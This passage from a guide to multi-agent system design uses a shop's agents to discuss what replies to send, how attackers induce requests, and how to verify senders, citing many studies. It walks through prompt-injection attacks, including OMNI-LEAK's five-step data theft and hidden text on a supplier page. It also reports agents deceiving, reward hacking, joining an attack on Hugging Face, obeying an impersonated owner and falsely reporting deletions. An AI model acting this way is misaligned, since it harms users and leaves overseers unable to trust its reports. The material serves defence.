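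An agent can also overstate an approval later, when it summarizes its own work to free up memory. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied such summaries from small open models. In one set of tasks, eight of the nine confirmed false approvals either stretched permission to delete one record to cover others or described a pending request as approved. These errors were rare, at 0.1% of summaries from one model and 1.3% from another in a later set, but agents acted on them. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

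Anthropic has changed Claude Code's notifications about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on an approval that nobody gave. The shop can add a check outside the model. Before the payment program sends $120, it should look up the approval on the message server and check that the order, amount and recipient match the payment.

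## Deciding what information to send back

A principal can answer the right question and still send too much information. Suppose a customer bought a coffee grinder from the shop's stall at a trade fair on 21 November and on 12 December asks to return it. The refund agent can't see stall sales, so it asks the lead agent for the customer's record. That record also contains the customer's address, phone number, other purchases and staff notes about an old complaint.

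The refund agent only needs to know whether the sale falls within the old 30-day window, which still applies to purchases made before 1 December. The lead agent can look that up and reply, "Yes, bought within 30 days."

### The least that lets the task continue

A reply should contain the least information that lets the task continue. The lead agent can work out what that is by considering what the refund agent would do with each possible answer. The refund agent will either accept or refuse the return. The customer's address doesn't affect that choice, and neither does the exact date, since 21 November and 25 November lead to the same refund.

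The refund agent reads strangers' emails and writes back to them, so any information it has could end up in a message to an outsider. The lead agent can't take information back after sending it. A short reply also limits how much could leak if an attacker caused the request.

With a short reply, the lead agent has to compare the dates itself, and the refund agent can't catch a mistake because it doesn't have the date. For a large payment, it may be worth sending the date so that both agents can check the comparison.

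A reply can take six forms, listed here from least to most revealing:

| Form | Example | What the refund agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Accept the return" | What to do, but not why |
| Yes or no | "Yes, bought within 30 days" | One fact about the purchase |
| Value | "Bought on 21 November" | The exact date |
| Extract | The line of the record for this sale | The date, item, price and payment method |
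| Document | The customer's whole record | The address, phone number, complaint and other purchases |
| Access | A login to the customer database | Every customer's record, including future ones |

Sending back only a decision reveals the least, but the refund agent can't explain it to the customer or apply it to the next case. Including the reason, as in "Yes, bought within 30 days", lets the agent do both.

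Answers that each reveal little can together reveal a lot. A supplier could persuade the supplier agent to ask repeatedly whether the manager would pay more than a given price, changing the price each time. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the manager's limit among 1,024 possible prices. The lead agent should therefore check its earlier answers on the same subject before it gives another.

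For common questions, the shop could write a small program that takes a customer, an item and a number of days, and returns only yes or no. The lead agent's model then wouldn't have to read the record either.

### Information and the setting it came from

Who should receive a piece of information depends partly on why it was shared, not just on whether it is secret. A customer's address is on the outside of every parcel, but the customer gave it to the shop for delivery. The shop should pass it to the courier but has no reason to give it to the supplier agent.

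*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) developed this idea into a theory of privacy. Contextual integrity means that information flows only in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it. Some of a setting's norms cover what kind of information belongs there. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who can appropriately discuss their physical condition, but not their salary, with a doctor. Other norms cover where the information may go afterwards.

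The theory describes a flow of information by the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it is passed on. Changing one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The lead agent can send the refund agent a customer's purchase date to settle a return, but it shouldn't send the same date to the supplier agent for a sales pitch.

Agents often break such norms even without an attacker. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks across applications such as email, calendars and Slack. Each task could be completed without revealing protected information. In one, a recruiter asked for a candidate update based on emails and documents, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra also sent the hiring manager the candidate's background check.

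The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks but leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest leak rate in Claude Code, at 32.5%. The same model leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, so the leak rate also depends on the program around the model.

The shop should expect lower rates than these in everyday work. The researchers wrote instructions that tempted agents to include too much, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. They also didn't show the tested agents the privacy rules.

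What the agents leaked is more useful to the shop:

| Type of information | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card information | 17.1% |

Agents seem to recognize information that looks sensitive but miss information that is sensitive only because of who receives it. Much of what the manager sends down the escalation channel is of the second type, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. A filter that searches for card numbers would not catch this.

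Running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. It would have reached 86% if every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, so the leaks cluster in certain tasks. The shop could look for such tasks by running its own common requests several times.

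In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday scenarios chosen to be difficult and found an average leakage rate of 67.9%. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, it sent all 12, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. A simple instruction can help prevent such leaks.

The researchers then told three of the models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that recipient, before writing. In runs where the models attempted the task, leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of outputs that contained everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The shop's lead agent could do the same before each reply by writing a few extra words.

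Another option is to check each message before one agent passes it to another. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) tests a check for whether a disclosure suits the task. In the check's automatic mode, agents kept 84.4% to 98.8% of the accuracy they had without protection.

### How data leaves through another agent

The lead agent also has to consider where the information in a reply could go next. The refund agent might never email a supplier, but what it learns could still reach one, because it reports to the lead agent, and the lead agent instructs the supplier agent, which emails suppliers.

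Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a system with this weakness. A lead agent worked with a database agent, which looked up employee information, and a notification agent, which sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to see it.

The attacker had no such permission, but could place text in the public table. The attack then had five steps:

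1. The attacker hid instructions in an ordinary field of the public table.
2. An authorized user asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in, and the database agent read the hidden text while looking up the answer.
3. The database agent followed the instructions and fetched the Social Security numbers, which it could do because this user had permission.
4. It returned them to the lead agent with an instruction to email them to the attacker.
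5. The lead agent passed this to the notification agent, which sent the email.

The researchers tested five models, with 3,000 runs each. The table shows the average number of user questions it took for one attack to succeed. The ranges cover three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knew the database's structure | Attacker didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
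| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no successes with the others | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

These rates come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Even a low rate can be dangerous. Naik and colleagues point out that at one success in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days, assuming about one question per person per day.

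Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on how the agents were arranged. In a version without the notification agent, the attacker used text to instruct the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data once in every 78 to 500 questions, even when the attacker didn't know the database's structure.

A strong lead agent did not make up for a weak subordinate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the lead agent and GPT-4.1 mini as the subordinate, attacks succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the malicious instructions, so the lead agent never saw the suspicious original wording. With the models swapped, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 questions.

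The access rule worked as intended, but it depended on who was asking, and answering the question required only a department name. If the database had released only the fields needed for that answer, the agent would have had no Social Security numbers to pass on. The shop should likewise limit what the lead agent can fetch to what each request needs, even when the user is the manager, who may see everything.

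### Agents that have to keep a secret

A principal may want to send a confidential reason along with a decision and ask the agent to keep it private. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) examines what agents do when someone then asks for the reason.

In a simulated company, four employees each had an agent arrange their work for the next few weeks. Alice and Carol had privately messaged colleagues that they didn't want to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to be paired with him. The agents could read those messages, and another employee's agent kept asking for concrete reasons. An agent that tried to avoid the pairing couldn't be honest, protect the secret and finish the task all at once.

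The main analysis covers ten runs of each of seven open-weight models, with two agents per run in the position of Alice or Carol. Of these 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other job. Another 66 misdirected, presenting a true consideration as if it were their real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with every job properly staffed.

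The researchers also varied the instruction about confidentiality:

| Instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

A specific instruction almost eliminated disclosure, but agents deceived more often with either a specific or a general instruction than with none. In a further test with five models, adding an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf didn't reduce false claims. Agents given the general instruction also revealed the secret indirectly. Before posting, they tended to check whether the message named Bob, but they still wrote that the "pairing" on his job was a problem.

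The percentages come from a single scenario designed to rule out easy solutions, so they may not apply elsewhere. One such solution was for Alice's agent to ask her whether she would rather reveal her reason or work with Bob. The agent couldn't ask because it had instructions not to wait for her approval, but it could have done so with a working escalation channel.

The study also gives the shop a reason to send a decision without its explanation. Suppose the manager has heard in confidence that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. If the manager tells the supplier agent, and the supplier asks why the orders have stopped, the agent may reveal the rumour or invent an excuse. To let the agent answer truthfully without knowing the rumour, the manager could instead write, "Don't order from this supplier. If they ask, tell them that I made the decision and they can contact me."

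### Keeping passwords away from the agent

Some information, such as passwords, should go directly to the program that needs it, without passing through an agent. Masking can miss a password that is already in a prompt, so keeping passwords out of prompts is safer.

The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an outside program ask the user for information while it handles a call from an AI application. In form mode, the application shows the user fields to fill in and returns the answers. The user must be able to review and change them before they are sent. The protocol forbids programs from using forms to request passwords, access keys or payment credentials, because the application can see what the user enters, but they may request ordinary details such as a name or an email address.

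For secrets, the program must use URL mode, which sends the user to a separate web page. Suppose the supplier agent needs prices from a supplier's portal, and a program that connects to the portal needs the manager's login:

1. The supplier agent's application asks the program for the price list.
2. The program has no login for the manager. It ends the call with a result that means "input required", which includes a web address and an explanation.
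3. The application shows the manager the full address and asks for permission to open it. It must not load the page in advance.
4. If the manager agrees, the application opens the page in a browser window that neither it nor the model can read.
5. The program confirms that the person on the page is the manager, who then enters the password. The program stores it under the manager's identity.
6. The application repeats its original call and reports that the manager accepted. If the login is ready, the program returns the price list. Otherwise, it can ask for input again.

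"Accept" in step 6 means only that the manager agreed to open the page. The application may repeat the call while the manager is still typing, so the program has to check whether the login is complete.

The identity check in step 5 protects against an attacker who starts their own request and sends the link to the manager. Without the check, if the manager entered a password, the program could connect the manager's portal account to the attacker's session.

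The protocol's July 2026 revision changed how the program asks its question and receives the answer. In the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the program sent its question to the application as a separate request and could send a notice when the user finished on the web page. Now, as in the sequence above, the program returns its question as a result and the application repeats its call (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The revision also removed the completion notice and its identifier, since the application learns the outcome by repeating its call.

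As a result, the program no longer needs to hold a connection open while the manager looks for a password. The program may now ask for information only while it is handling a call, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that every prompt now traces back to something the user or their agent started.

The token the application returns with the answers can hold the program's notes about the unfinished call, so Model Context Protocol requires programs to assume an attacker may have altered it. If the token affects what someone can access, the program must be able to detect changes to it. The specification also recommends tying the token to one user and one request and having it expire soon. These measures don't stop someone from using the same token twice, so a program that makes payments needs its own record of used tokens.

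Agent Client Protocol (2026) adopted the same two modes in July 2026 but kept an optional completion notice. According to Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, VS Code and OpenAI's Codex supported both modes in August 2026, while Vercel's own toolkit supported only forms and the Gemini command-line program supported neither. If the supplier agent's application can't open a separate page, the manager should set up the login in advance, and the program must not fall back on a form.

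URL mode hides the password from the supplier agent, but a compromised agent could still place an order through the portal program if the program's account allows it. The shop should therefore give the program an account that can only read prices. A dishonest program could also ignore the rule and request a password in a form, so the manager should decline any form that asks for one.

### What else a reply should carry

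An agent may keep an answer and use it again, so the reply should include the limits on its use. Suppose the supplier agent asks whether a ten-day delivery time is acceptable:

| Field | The manager's reply |
|---|---|
| Answer | Yes, up to ten days |
| Scope | Kettle orders under $500 |
| Expires | 31 January |
| May be passed on | To the lead agent, but not to suppliers |
| Fact or preference | Preference |

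Without a scope, the supplier agent might apply the ten-day limit to an urgent order for spare parts. Without an expiry date, the agent might still be using it next autumn, when the shop needs stock quickly for Christmas. A supplier that learned the shop would accept ten days would have less reason to offer five.

The last field affects what the agent does when circumstances change. The agent can check and correct a fact, such as "The supplier's warehouse closes on 24 December", but only the manager can change a preference, such as "Up to ten days". If a supplier offers delivery in 11 days at half the price, the agent should ask the manager whether the saving is worth the extra day.

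The Model Context Protocol has two similar fields for some of the data that programs return, such as files and lists of tools. One gives the number of milliseconds the data should stay fresh, and the other indicates whether a shared system between the program and the application may keep a copy. These fields don't apply to answers from users, but the shop's server could use the same idea.

The server can refuse to deliver an expired reply or to forward one marked as private, but it can't easily stop an agent from repeating a reply's content in its own words. The results from *Trilemma* suggest that a specific restriction works much better than a general one, so the manager should write "Don't tell suppliers that we would accept ten days" instead of "Keep this confidential".

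### Replies that are too thin

A principal can also send too little. If the grinder's price has risen from $38 to $45 since the trade fair, the answer "Yes, bought within 30 days" may lead the refund agent to refund $45. "Yes, bought within 30 days for $38" prevents this mistake. The agent still doesn't need the card details, which the payment program can take from the record of the sale.

When a reply leaves out something the agent needs, the agent has to guess or ask again. Using the earlier figures, a guess the agent is 80% sure of leads to an average of six minutes spent fixing mistakes, while a second question takes the manager two minutes. But the second question has to wait in the queue, perhaps until the next day, and the manager has to remember what the first one was about.

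Automatically removing sensitive information can leave replies incomplete. Goel and Gurevych used a separate model to remove private details from three agents' messages before they were sent. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it also removed details that the recipient needed. The lead agent can see the refund agent's question, so it is better able to choose what to include.

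If the lead agent leaves something out on purpose, it should tell the refund agent. Otherwise, the refund agent may assume the information doesn't exist, or search for it elsewhere. The lead agent could write, "I haven't included the customer's address. If you need it, tell me what for." If the refund agent replies that it has to send a prepaid return label, the lead agent can have the courier's system print the address on the label and send the refund agent only the tracking number.

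## How attackers and other agents can cause a request

Keeping replies short matters most when someone other than the agent chose the question. An outsider can choose it by planting text where the agent will read it. Other agents can also prompt a question without an outsider, because agents sometimes copy each other.

### From a supplier's page to the manager

Suppose the manager asks the supplier agent to find the cheapest source for 200 kettles. One supplier wants to know what the shop pays other suppliers and hides text in its price page.

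1. The supplier agent opens the page to read the prices. The page also contains text that a browser doesn't display, but the model receives it along with the prices.
2. The model treats the hidden text as part of its task. It concludes that it can't judge this offer without knowing what the shop pays its other suppliers.
3. It writes a request: "What do we pay our other kettle suppliers per unit? I need this to judge a new offer."
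4. The message server checks the agent's key, numbers the request and delivers it to the lead agent.
5. The lead agent finds no answer in the manager's notes, so it passes the request to the manager with the original fields attached.
6. The manager replies with three prices, the lowest of which is $17.
7. The supplier agent tells the supplier that the shop already pays $17 and asks for a better offer. The supplier now knows what price it has to beat.

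The supplier agent might have asked the same question without the hidden text, since a buyer comparing offers needs to know current prices. The manager therefore can't detect the attack from the wording, or from the list of outside sources, which would include the supplier's page even in an honest request.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't have to deal with the agent directly while it works. The supplier therefore never had to contact the shop, and the text could have been on the page for weeks.

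An agent sends a request through an ordinary tool call, and the question is one of the values it supplies. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that injected instructions can influence which tool an agent selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. An attacker could therefore affect the question and the agent's stated reason for asking it.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) includes tests in which an attacker's planted instruction leaves out details that the agent needs, so the agent has to get them from its user. The attacker doesn't need to know those details. An agent that has learned to ask whenever a specific detail is missing, which is usually the right thing to do, may ask here too.

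An agent may also be easier to mislead after it has asked a question. *ASPI* (2026) compares the same malicious instruction in ordinary tool results and in replies that also contain information the agent asked for. It concludes that seeking clarification makes agents more vulnerable. In the shop, the supplier agent might email a supplier to ask for a missing delivery date, and the reply could contain malicious instructions along with the date the agent needs.

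### What an attacker can want

Prices are only one thing an attacker could get through the channel:

| Aim | What reaches the manager | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "What do we pay our other kettle suppliers?" | The price to beat |
| An approval | "May I pay the $400 deposit to the supplier's new account?" | Money that the agent has no authority to send |
| A change of plan | "Two suppliers have stopped selling this kettle. Should I drop them from the comparison?" | Fewer competitors |
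| The manager's time | Thirty questions about small differences in packaging | An hour of the manager's attention, and probably less careful answers afterwards |

A change of plan may be the hardest to notice, because the manager reveals no secret and approves no payment. The harm comes from a false claim in the question. If the two suppliers still sell the kettle, the manager has removed the shop's best offers by agreeing to what looks like a routine update.

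An attack on the manager's time can succeed even if the manager refuses every request. Thirty questions at two minutes each take an hour, and the refund agent's real question has to wait. An attacker could also combine the aims by sending the harmless questions first and the request about the $400 deposit last, when the manager may be approving requests by habit.

### How often injected text gets through

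In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. A lead agent divided the work among five others, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker controlled some of the material the agents read, but none of the agents.

The researchers defined 14 types of attack and wrote 50 malicious inputs for each, reworking those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. The agents had instructions to reject unauthorized requests.

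| Category | How the attack arrives | Average success rate | Range across types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the user's own input | 19% | 16–22% |
| Indirect | In results from tools, such as retrieved documents | 43% | 38–48% |
| Between agents | In a message from one agent to another | 31% | 26–36% |
| Cascading | Through the lead agent's coordination of the others | 28% | 24–32% |

The most successful attack between agents hid instructions in a compromised agent's output and worked in 36% of attempts. Output that imitated the format of system messages worked in 34%. Very long replies that pushed the receiving agent's own instructions out of its context window worked in 28%, and instructions that caused an agent to request work from agents outside the normal chain worked in 26%.

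The cascading attacks used the lead agent to spread one agent's problem to the others. They caused it to send tasks to the wrong agent (32%), spoil the combined result (28%) or keep a compromised job running (24%). In an example from Paul and Nandy, a tool result contains an instruction for the compliance agent to approve everything. The compliance agent sends an approval to the lead agent, which trusts it and passes it on without checking.

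These rates are probably too high for current models. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest of the three rates for each type of attack. But they used a fixed set of inputs, and an attacker who keeps adapting could succeed more often. The ranking of the categories is probably more useful to the shop than the exact rates. It suggests that the agents that read outside material need the most protection.

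To take over the lead agent, an outside attacker usually has to compromise an agent that reads outside material, then compromise the lead agent through a message from that agent. If the average rates of 43% and 31% applied, and the two steps were independent, about 13% of attempts would succeed at both. An attacker who only wants to induce a request may need only the first step. The supplier agent's question about prices, for example, contains no instructions for the lead agent, which can pass it on while working as intended.

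The study's measure would also miss many induced requests. The supplier agent is allowed to ask its principal about prices, so the attack on the kettle order would not have counted as a success unless the agent also did something out of scope.

### What agents copy from one another

Agents can also cause bad requests without an attacker. Suppose the supplier agent marks a routine question as urgent and gets an answer in five minutes. If the refund agent and the code agent can read that exchange, they may start marking their own routine questions as urgent. Soon the manager can't tell which questions are urgent.

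Studies of influence between agents have mostly been about cheating on tasks, not questions to a principal, so they apply to this example only indirectly. The most detailed, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break the rules by writing code just to pass that test.

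Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among these, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method, so if the lead agent turned down a falsely urgent question on a board that everyone could read, the others would still see how to write one.

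Telling agents how the system accepted work also led more of them to cheat. Of 68 single agents told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 30 cheated, even though they saw no teammate's work. Of 68 who weren't told this, 4 cheated. The shop should therefore be careful about telling its agents which kinds of request get the fastest answers.

The effect varied with the task and the model. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

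Claude models are still not safe in every setting. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat, and that systems could start sending more tasks to the agents that cheated. A lead agent that judges its subordinates by speed could also end up giving more work to those that cheat.

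Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that cheating arose in a Google DeepMind experiment without the company planting it. The company gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library to which the system added every accepted solution. They had correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Other agents learned how to exploit it from the library and later from messages, and within 27 minutes they had used it to "solve" the remaining 34.

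Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that hesitated first. Some of these hesitant agents concluded from the accepted solutions that the ban on cheating was a bluff, and others gave up on honest work because cheaters kept finishing first. Another 62% never noticed what was happening, and 24% refused to cheat and objected.

### When agents resist

Hearing that another agent broke a rule seems to have less effect than seeing its accepted work. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs that they couldn't complete without editing a protected test. In 104 runs, the agent read that another agent had edited the test, and none did the same, whether or not the other agent had been punished. In most of these runs, the instructions said that a peer's behaviour never counts as permission, which may have helped. A forged message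 claiming the principal's permission was more dangerous and led to three forbidden edits in other runs.

The reports seemed to make agents ask for a person more often. Under instructions to stop if they found a flawed test, Fable escalated in none of 7 runs without a report and in 6 of 14 runs with one. Under stricter instructions, Gemini escalated in 3 of 6 runs without a report and in 11 of 13 with one. The samples are small, but they suggest that a report about one agent can cause another to contact its principal. The extra requests could be useful here, because the principal would learn about a real problem.

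*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that cause an agent to pass them on to other agents. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project. The researchers gave one agent such an idea and let it only send direct messages. They had a model revise the idea's wording over many rounds to make it spread better.

Ideas about protecting whales spread more easily than harmful ones, such as the idea that AI should dominate people. Gemini 3 Flash adopted that idea, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas seldom spread beyond that second agent.

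In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards. An idea lasted longest if the agent wrote it into the instructions file that its program loaded at every start. Agents with the idea in that file passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. The shop can reduce this risk by not letting agents edit their own permanent instructions.

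Messages alone failed to spread the ideas through a mock social network. Agents trusted posts there less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the ideas. Cheating did spread rapidly through shared records, but an accepted cheat offers an immediate solution to an agent's current task. A shop's board would be more like those records, since the shop's agents would look there for help with their work.

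### Agents that correct one another

Agents that can read each other's messages can also spot mistakes. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings.

The timing and position of a warning made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. Warnings in the team chat worked, but a note from an honest agent in the record of submissions barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. An organization that wants its agents to warn each other should therefore give warnings a separate place and deliver them early.

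A general warning can work even if it is given before anything has gone wrong. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even when the researchers revised the ideas to get past the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to remove the idea from its own files.

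Zhang also tested teams of three agents that shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the code themselves before accepting it. Teams of three different models identified the contradictory test in 19 of 21 runs, while teams of three copies of Sol did so in 14 of 21. Sol often found the problem first, Fable told the others what they must not do and escalated, and Gemini checked the claims against the rules.

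However, the board did not prevent duplicate requests. In one run, three copies of Sol sent ten escalations about the same broken tool. The problem could be much worse in a shop where ten agents each reported a payment outage to the manager separately.

Corrections also need someone with the power to act on them. In DeepMind's experiment, the agents that objected posted public warnings, filed bug reports and proposed fixes. But Clark reports that nobody was watching the feedback line, their escalation channel, in real time, and the agents had no way to challenge a solution or remove it from the library.

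METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more serious failure during a security test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found no agent that tried to alert a person, although many recognized that the attack was outside their task. Some saw no way to report it, while others raised concerns on the board and treated the other agents as the authority.

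The agents on that board sometimes restrained each other. In one case, an agent asked the others before taking a step it thought might be wrong, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, METR found, which makes asking agents that are already breaking the rules together a poor substitute for asking a principal.

### Private lines or a shared board

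The shop has to decide which of its agents can read each other's messages. It can use private lines, where each subordinate agent exchanges messages only with its principal, or a shared board, where every agent can read the others' questions and the answers they get.

Private lines limit how far a bad message can travel. If three agents can read each other's messages, there are six direct paths for one to influence another. With 20 agents, there are 380. Private lines remove all of these and leave only the path through the principal. The supplier agent's hidden instructions would have no direct way to reach the refund agent, which can pay out money. Private lines also keep confidential answers away from agents that don't need them.

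But private lines make everything depend on the lead agent, which can still carry a problem from one agent to another. They also prevent agents from correcting mistakes outside their own work. Suppose a supplier's page falsely states that a competitor has stopped selling kettles. The code agent, which maintains the shop's stock feed, could see that the competitor updated its kettle listing this morning, but on private lines it would never read the claim.

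A shared board would let the code agent object before the manager dropped the competitor. It could also save the manager from answering the same question twice, if the agents check the board before they ask. But it also lets one compromised agent reach all the others at once, and every agent can see which requests succeed.

The shop can get much of the benefit of both private lines and a shared board. Requests and answers should go over the private lines, and a small board can carry warnings and facts that the lead agent has checked, such as "Supplier B still sells this kettle, according to today's stock feed." Keeping requests off the board prevents agents from copying tricks from requests that succeeded or that the manager refused.

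Agents should be able to post warnings without waiting for the lead agent, because a warning is most useful before anyone has accepted the bad work. The server can limit each warning to a few fields, such as the source, the suspected problem and the evidence, which leaves less room for hidden instructions. It should also send serious warnings to the manager, who can stop the work.

An attacker could also use this board, for example by having a compromised supplier agent warn the others about an honest competitor. The agents should treat a warning as a reason to check, as the teams in Zhang's study usually did, and not as an instruction. If the shop can afford it, the checking agent should run on a different model, because copies of the same model are more likely to miss the same thing.

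## Checking the sender and the facts a request asserts

Before an agent acts on another agent's message, it needs to know who sent it, whether the events it describes happened, and whether someone authorized to approve the action did so. For example, the refund agent might write to the lead agent, "The customer has sent the espresso machine back, and the manager has approved the $120 refund." The refund agent's key shows who sent the message, but not whether the customer returned the machine or the manager approved the refund.

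The agent needs to check separately whether the machine is in the warehouse and whether the refund has been approved. The machine may have arrived without anyone approving the refund, or the manager may have approved the refund on condition that the machine arrives first.

Digital signatures show who sent a message. The sender's program uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If a forged courier notice convinces the refund agent that the machine arrived, the agent's program will still produce a valid signature for that false statement. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that authentication identifies the sender, but it is the sender's honesty that is in doubt. Language models also sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so a signed statement can be false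 even without an attacker.

### Agents that met a false owner

An agent can be wrong even about who sent a request if it judges the sender's identity from the wrong evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents in a live laboratory. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had memory files, email accounts, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, the person with administrative control over it.

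One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't belong to Chris, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempts and judged the sender mainly by name and tone. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and give administrative access to someone else. In a later test, another researcher used the same false name to have Ash send its contacts an email about an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about a named person.

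In other attempts, a researcher sent an agent fake system announcements, instructions inside an image, and text that imitated configuration commands. The agent followed none of them, and it resisted more than 14 variations of a trick that used false authority tags.

In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but Shapira and colleagues note that their check was circular. The agents asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. The two agents then reassured each other, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, which would have left a real owner with no way to regain control of the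 agents.

Ash also accepted rules that changed after it had agreed to them. A researcher persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added instructions to the document. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but it complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It once removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. In the shop, the manager's approval of a supplier's online terms should likewise apply only to the version the manager read.

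Agents also gave false accounts of their own work. One agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

These cases show that such failures can happen with real tools, but not how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The refusals are limited evidence too, since a different wording might have worked. The cases also can't show which model is safer, because Ash ran on Kimi, Doug and Mira ran on Claude, and they faced different attacks. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people contact its agents directly.

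The impersonation is still a useful warning to the shop, because a program that checked the user ID in every channel would have stopped it, even with the same model.

### Evidence that the sender can't write

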